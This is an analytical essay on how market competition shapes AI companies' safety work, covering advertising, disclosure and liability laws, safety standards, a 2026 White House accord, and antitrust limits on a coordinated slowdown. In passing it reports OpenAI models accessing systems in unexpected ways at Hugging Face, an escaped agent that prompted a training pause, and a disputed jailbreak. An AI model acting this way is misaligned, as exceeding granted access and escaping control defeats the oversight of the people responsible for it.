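Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials in February 2026 mocked OpenAI's decision to put adverts in ChatGPT. Like Google when it promoted Chrome partly on its security, Anthropic was using a protection for users to attack a larger rival. But Anthropic's claim was much easier to check, because anyone can see whether an answer comes with an advert, at least if the company labels it. Chrome's users had to rely on reviewers and hacking contests.

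Claude rose from 42nd in the App Store before the commercials to the top ten afterwards. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that it had stayed there since, but Lee reports that it was more than 20 places below first on 22 February, so the effect seems to have faded before the Pentagon dispute. A Super Bowl commercial would also raise most apps' rankings, whatever it promised. The $6.46 figure from Zou's survey is better evidence that people dislike sponsored answers, though it has the weaknesses of any hypothetical price.

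Anthropic could also make this promise more cheaply than OpenAI. The Next Web's *Claude earns more revenue per user than ChatGPT, Sensor Tower finds* reports that 13 percent of Claude's users pay for a subscription, the highest rate of any major assistant, and that Claude has no cheap plan. ChatGPT has far more users who pay little or nothing, and adverts are one of the few ways to earn money from them.

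A company that shows no adverts in its assistant has one less reason to keep people talking, which may be good for users who are lonely or distressed. The assistant can still flatter them or give dangerous advice. Chrome's isolation of web pages from each other, by contrast, protected even people who had never heard of the feature.

### Protections that users cannot judge

Users can judge adverts, warmth and refusals because they see them in the conversation. They can't see what happens to their data, but a company can explain that in a sentence, and Zou's participants cared once they knew. Knowledge also seems to affect what people do. Zou found that people who knew their assistant's training policy used about a third of a privacy tool more than others, twice the difference associated with an extra point of concern on a five-point scale. (People who go looking for such tools may also learn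 the policy on the way.)

Among people who had heard of Claude, 76 percent of users ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41 percent of non-users. Experience with Claude may have built that trust, or people may choose assistants they already trust. Even if use builds trust, users learn very little from months of good answers about recipes and spreadsheets about how an assistant would respond to someone trying to build a weapon. Users who could judge the safeguards against such requests would still have little reason to pay for them, since most of the benefit goes to strangers.

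In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic shut down its most powerful models over a disputed jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The Next Web thought the clash had helped Claude win customers, as the Pentagon dispute had in March, but its card data end in mid-May, before the shutdown. Claude's daily app users peaked in June and had fallen 12.4 percent by August. The users who left may have done so because of the safeguards, the loss of the best models or something else. Few of them could have tested whether the government was right about the jailbreak.

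## Rules that change what firms compete on

Where users can't or won't reward safety work, governments can change what companies gain from it. Requiring companies to publish safety tests and incidents helps users judge risks they can't see for themselves. Making companies pay for damage gives them a reason to prevent harm to others. Minimum standards delay rivals too, so a company that takes time for safety work is less likely to fall behind. Companies can also try to agree among themselves to slow down, if the law allows it.

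### Publishing tests and incidents

Disclosure has a better record on earlier platforms than the other remedies. Companies patched flaws much sooner once the public knew about them, and phone makers began competing on years of support once buyers could compare their promises. The information in both cases was simple, a date or a number of years, while the results of AI safety tests are much harder to compare.

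California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident.

The incident reports required by SB 53 will not help people choose an AI assistant, because they go to California's Office of Emergency Services, which publishes only anonymous summaries. Some secrecy is sensible, since a report may describe a weakness that criminals could use. Disclosure programmes for browser flaws give companies a waiting period before details are published, but this would work less well for AI because a company may still not have a reliable fix when the period ends.

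SB 53 also requires a company to follow the framework it has published, so reputation is no longer its only reason to keep its promises. But the company writes the framework and can change it if it publishes its reasons. It can still include a clause that relaxes its safeguards when a rival relaxes its own.

### Making companies pay for harm

The best evidence for liability is Anderson's comparison of cash machines, which found much less fraud at banks that had to bear disputed losses. Liability has to be stricter where competition is stronger. In the earlier worked example, a company facing strong rivals would test only if it bore at least 60 percent of the expected harm, compared with 8 percent if its rivals were weak. A law that raised its share from 10 to 30 percent would therefore not lead it to test in the more competitive market.

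The European Union is about to make liability stricter. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the company was careless. A missing security update can count as a defect. Privacy violations alone do not make a company liable under the directive, so it would have done little to help people whose voice assistants recorded them by mistake.

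Proving the link between a company's conduct and the harm is often the hardest part. The Alexa customers failed on this point, and the Raine family still has to prove that OpenAI's testing decisions contributed to their son's death. A company also can't pay out more than it owns. If a company worth $500 billion caused $2 trillion of damage, it would pay for at most a quarter of it, however strict the law was.

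The choice of which company in the chain pays for accidents may matter less than it seems. Tsoy found similar results when he made the supplier of a language model liable for accidents instead of leaving the costs with the firms that use it, presumably because the two sides can adjust the fee they negotiate. This explanation does not apply to people who use ChatGPT directly, because they don't negotiate a fee.

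Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reported that on 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco under California's laws against unfair business practices. The groups want the court to prevent harm by blocking further development of the most advanced models.

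Since 2004, private plaintiffs under California's unfair-competition law have had to show that they lost money or property. This is a serious obstacle when the worst harm has not happened yet, although California's courts have sometimes counted an organisation's spending on opposing a practice as such a loss. An order in this suit would stop five major rivals at once but leave everyone else free to continue. The suit relies on the companies' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. If courts punish companies for such warnings, executives will have a reason to keep their worries to themselves, and the dangers will be even harder for outsiders to see.

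### When every rival has to wait

The worked example also shows why a company might want a rule that slows it down. Suppose two companies each bear 10 percent of the harm from their own products. If both test for three months, customers have no better alternative, so each company loses only $8 million, as it would with weak rivals, and saves $10 million in expected harm. If only one tests, it loses $60 million, most of it to the other. The table compares one company's result in each case with its result if both ship at once.

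| | Rival tests | Rival ships at once |
|---|---|---|
| **Company tests** | Gains $2 million | Loses $50 million |
| **Company ships at once** | Gains about $50 million | No change |

Each company does better by shipping without testing, whatever its rival does, yet both would be better off if both tested. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied to AI companies. A rule that makes both companies test solves the problem, but a rule that binds only one leaves that company $50 million worse off. Coverage therefore matters more for a minimum standard than for almost any other remedy. A company that bore only 5 percent of the harm would oppose even a rule that bound everyone, because it would save $5 million and lose $8 million.

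The European Union's rules for phones and tablets, which have applied since June 2025, cover every maker that sells there. Updates must remain available for at least five years after a maker stops selling a model. Security updates must arrive within four months of their release by the operating system's developer. (The text refers to makers that provide updates, which leaves some room to argue that a maker could provide none.)

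These requirements are modest for expensive phones. If a model is on sale for two years, five more years of updates bring the total to seven, which Google and Samsung had already promised for their best phones. The four-month limit is also lenient, since the average model on American carriers already got about four updates a year, enough to meet it if they were well spaced. The rule probably matters most for cheap phones, whose makers had promised much less. Its full effect won't be measurable for years, because the main obligation begins only when a model is no longer sold.

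The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers far more products, and it requires stricter checks for those it lists as important, including browsers, operating systems and voice assistants for the home. Since September 2026, makers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw in their product. From December 2027, they may not sell a product with a known flaw that attackers could exploit, and they will normally have to provide security updates for at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide sales, whichever is higher.

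The ban on known flaws targets the habit of shipping products first and repairing them later. It is too early to tell whether the ban will work, since it has not taken effect and the reporting duty is only three months old. By itself, the ban gives companies no reason to look for flaws before release, but the Act separately requires makers to assess risks and test their products.

Regulators can count the years of updates a phone receives, but there is no comparable number for the safety of a language model. The closest European equivalent to the phone update rules is the EU's AI Act. Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce their risks and report on them, which raises the minimum for all of these companies. Tests before release often fail to predict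 how a model will behave, so a company could meet such requirements and still release a dangerous model.

Economic models give different results for weak safety standards. Tsoy reports that Laufer and colleagues, who modelled one supplier and one firm, found that a weak standard could reduce investment in safety. He does not find this effect when several firms compete and bargain with the supplier. In his model, a minimum safety level raises investment whether it applies to the supplier or to the firms. A strict minimum also cuts their profits, which might slow the adoption of AI or make the supplier leave the market. He considers only ordinary accidents, so his results don't show how strict the rules for catastrophic risks should be.

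### American rules for AI

Illinois has passed the strictest of the three state laws. SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027 and is the first to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Auditors can examine evidence that a company would never publish, but if they check only whether the company follows its own framework, they could approve a company whose framework is very weak.

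| Rule | Main requirement | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Published frameworks, incident reports within 15 days | Mainly large developers |
| New York, RAISE Act | Published frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Large developers |
| White House accord | Internal controls, external auditors, board reviews | Six companies that volunteered |

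The state laws cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so none of the three gains an advantage by being exempt. The laws put few or no duties on small companies, although a small company can also build a dangerous model. The penalties are low. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, while the company in the worked example would lose $60 million by waiting. A company that obeys these laws probably does so to protect its reputation, or because it fears that a violation would hurt it in a later lawsuit.

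The federal government has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord's commitments as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly drafted the accord, and Microsoft and Amazon attended the event but did not sign.

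The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House announced that each company would:

- form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026
- announce by the same day how and when it will introduce technical safety controls
- have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027
- aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by 31 January.

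The White House says the controls are supposed to ensure, among other things, that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways" (quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). OpenAI's models had done this at Hugging Face in July.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company also chooses its own auditor and sets its own minimum standards. This is a weak safety requirement, but a shared timetable lets each company see whether its rivals are doing the same work, which reduces the fear of being the only one to slow down. The makers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which together had 84 percent of assistant users in May, all signed. The makers of Copilot and Alexa+ did not, and neither did any Chinese company.

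### The proposal to slow down together

AI companies had asked for stronger rules before the accord. In June 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that AI models should go through rigorous testing like cars, aircraft and drugs, and that the government should be able to block or reverse a release, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In late July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported that they wanted the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if it became necessary.

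On 12 September Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. He proposed that companies meet stricter safety requirements as their models became more powerful, including audits and tests of how a model works internally. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX's AI company and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals the same day.

Three days later, OpenAI revealed that it had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). The Information reported that the three were also discussing a new body to set common standards, as summarised in International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026). Such a body could let one company slow down without falling behind its rivals, so it would solve the same problem as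 a legal minimum standard if the companies kept to the standards it set.

Rivals have cooperated on safety without delaying their products. Browser makers share Google's list of dangerous sites, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Agreeing to delay products is different, because customers lose something when every seller waits.

### When an agreement breaks the law

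The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by weighing their benefits to competition against the harm. They usually skip this weighing for agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output, and simply condemn them. Felstead thinks an agreement to pause AI development could fall into this second group.

He compares four versions of a plan by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which new models are tested independently for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and similar models, and other developers do the same. Work resumes only once adequate precautions are in place.

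| Version | How the pause comes about | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each company decides alone | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Contract | Companies promise one another to pause | Considerable |
| Shared auditor | Each company promises the same auditor to pause when any company's model fails | Uncertain, but the companies have a better defence |
| Law | The government requires the pause | None |

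A benefit to safety may not be a legal defence for restricting competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had forbidden its members to compete on price when bidding for work. It said that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, which is a version of the crowding-out argument. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself could be the danger, and said that only Congress could exempt an industry on such grounds.

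Subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the assistant of Musk's company, sued the four companies on 18 September. They say the companies illegally agreed, largely on the day of Amodei's essay, to a slowdown that would reduce the value of paid subscriptions, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The case's obvious weakness is that four executives publicly supporting the same idea is not necessarily an agreement, and courts have not treated rivals' parallel behaviour as one without more evidence. OpenAI did pause training that month, but it blamed an escaped agent, and it released a new model in November. The companies also face a separate lawsuit that asks a court to make them go beyond slowing down and stop.

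Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government to mediate, or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption, and its head of policy, Chris Lehane, pointed out that airlines may already share sensitive safety information. Miller also argues, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. OpenAI and Miller may be right about sharing test results, but that does not settle whether companies are allowed to agree on when to release a model.

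The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, polled antitrust specialists for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption, but many wanted guidance from regulators. The Justice Department can, for example, tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. Such guidance seems better than an exemption because officials could approve a shared test without also permitting agreements on prices or launch dates, and they could withdraw their approval more easily than Congress could repeal a law.

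### Protecting the public or protecting large companies

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, according to Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. In his view, they were asking for barriers that would protect them from new competitors. Senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would agree to an exemption, as Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse. (Ferguson is also a vice chair of the task force that met the six companies in December to set the accord's deadlines.)

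Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, called the proposal "a cartel by another name". He could be right even though he competes with the companies he was criticising.

The most specific complaint is about models whose weights anyone can download. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, noted that large American companies were warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models of this kind were eroding their commercial advantage. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compared the situation to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that generic drugs never reach the market. If the government could block any model that failed a safety test, a model with downloadable weights might never pass, because its developer can't stop people from removing the safeguards after release.

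A company can't recall published weights, so a stricter test before release may be justified even if it helps Anthropic. Most small open models would pass a test that measured only how dangerous a model is without its safeguards. The test would be harder to dismiss as a way of suppressing competition if the same standard applied to a company that had poorly protected its own model's weights against theft.

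Compliance costs are a separate problem because they weigh more heavily on small companies. A $5 million audit takes 1 percent of revenue at a company with $500 million in revenue, but 0.05 percent at one with $10 billion. This is why revenue thresholds like New York's make sense. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill that OpenAI supports, would likewise require outside audits only of the leading companies. Such thresholds address much of the complaint that rules burden small rivals, but they could exempt a small company that builds a dangerous model.

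What an agreement lets companies do matters more than their motives, which can't settle the argument because a selfish company and a sincere one would both want the rule in the worked example. Companies that promise not to release a model until it passes a published test can still compete to pass first, whereas a promise to release no sooner than a rival protects both companies from competition even when their models are safe.

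Agreements can also lower safety. In Tsoy's model, a cartel free to choose the safety level would set it lower than competing firms do. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint research programme to delay pollution-control devices, and they settled without admitting it. An exemption for AI companies should therefore let them agree on minimum safeguards but never on a maximum.

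A law that required the same tests of every company would avoid the antitrust problem. In July, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill that would instead exempt some safety cooperation from antitrust law. In September, three other senators, including Majority Leader John Thune, were working on a proposal that would reportedly let the Commerce Secretary send government auditors to test models. Thune said then that getting anything done in the near term would be challenging.
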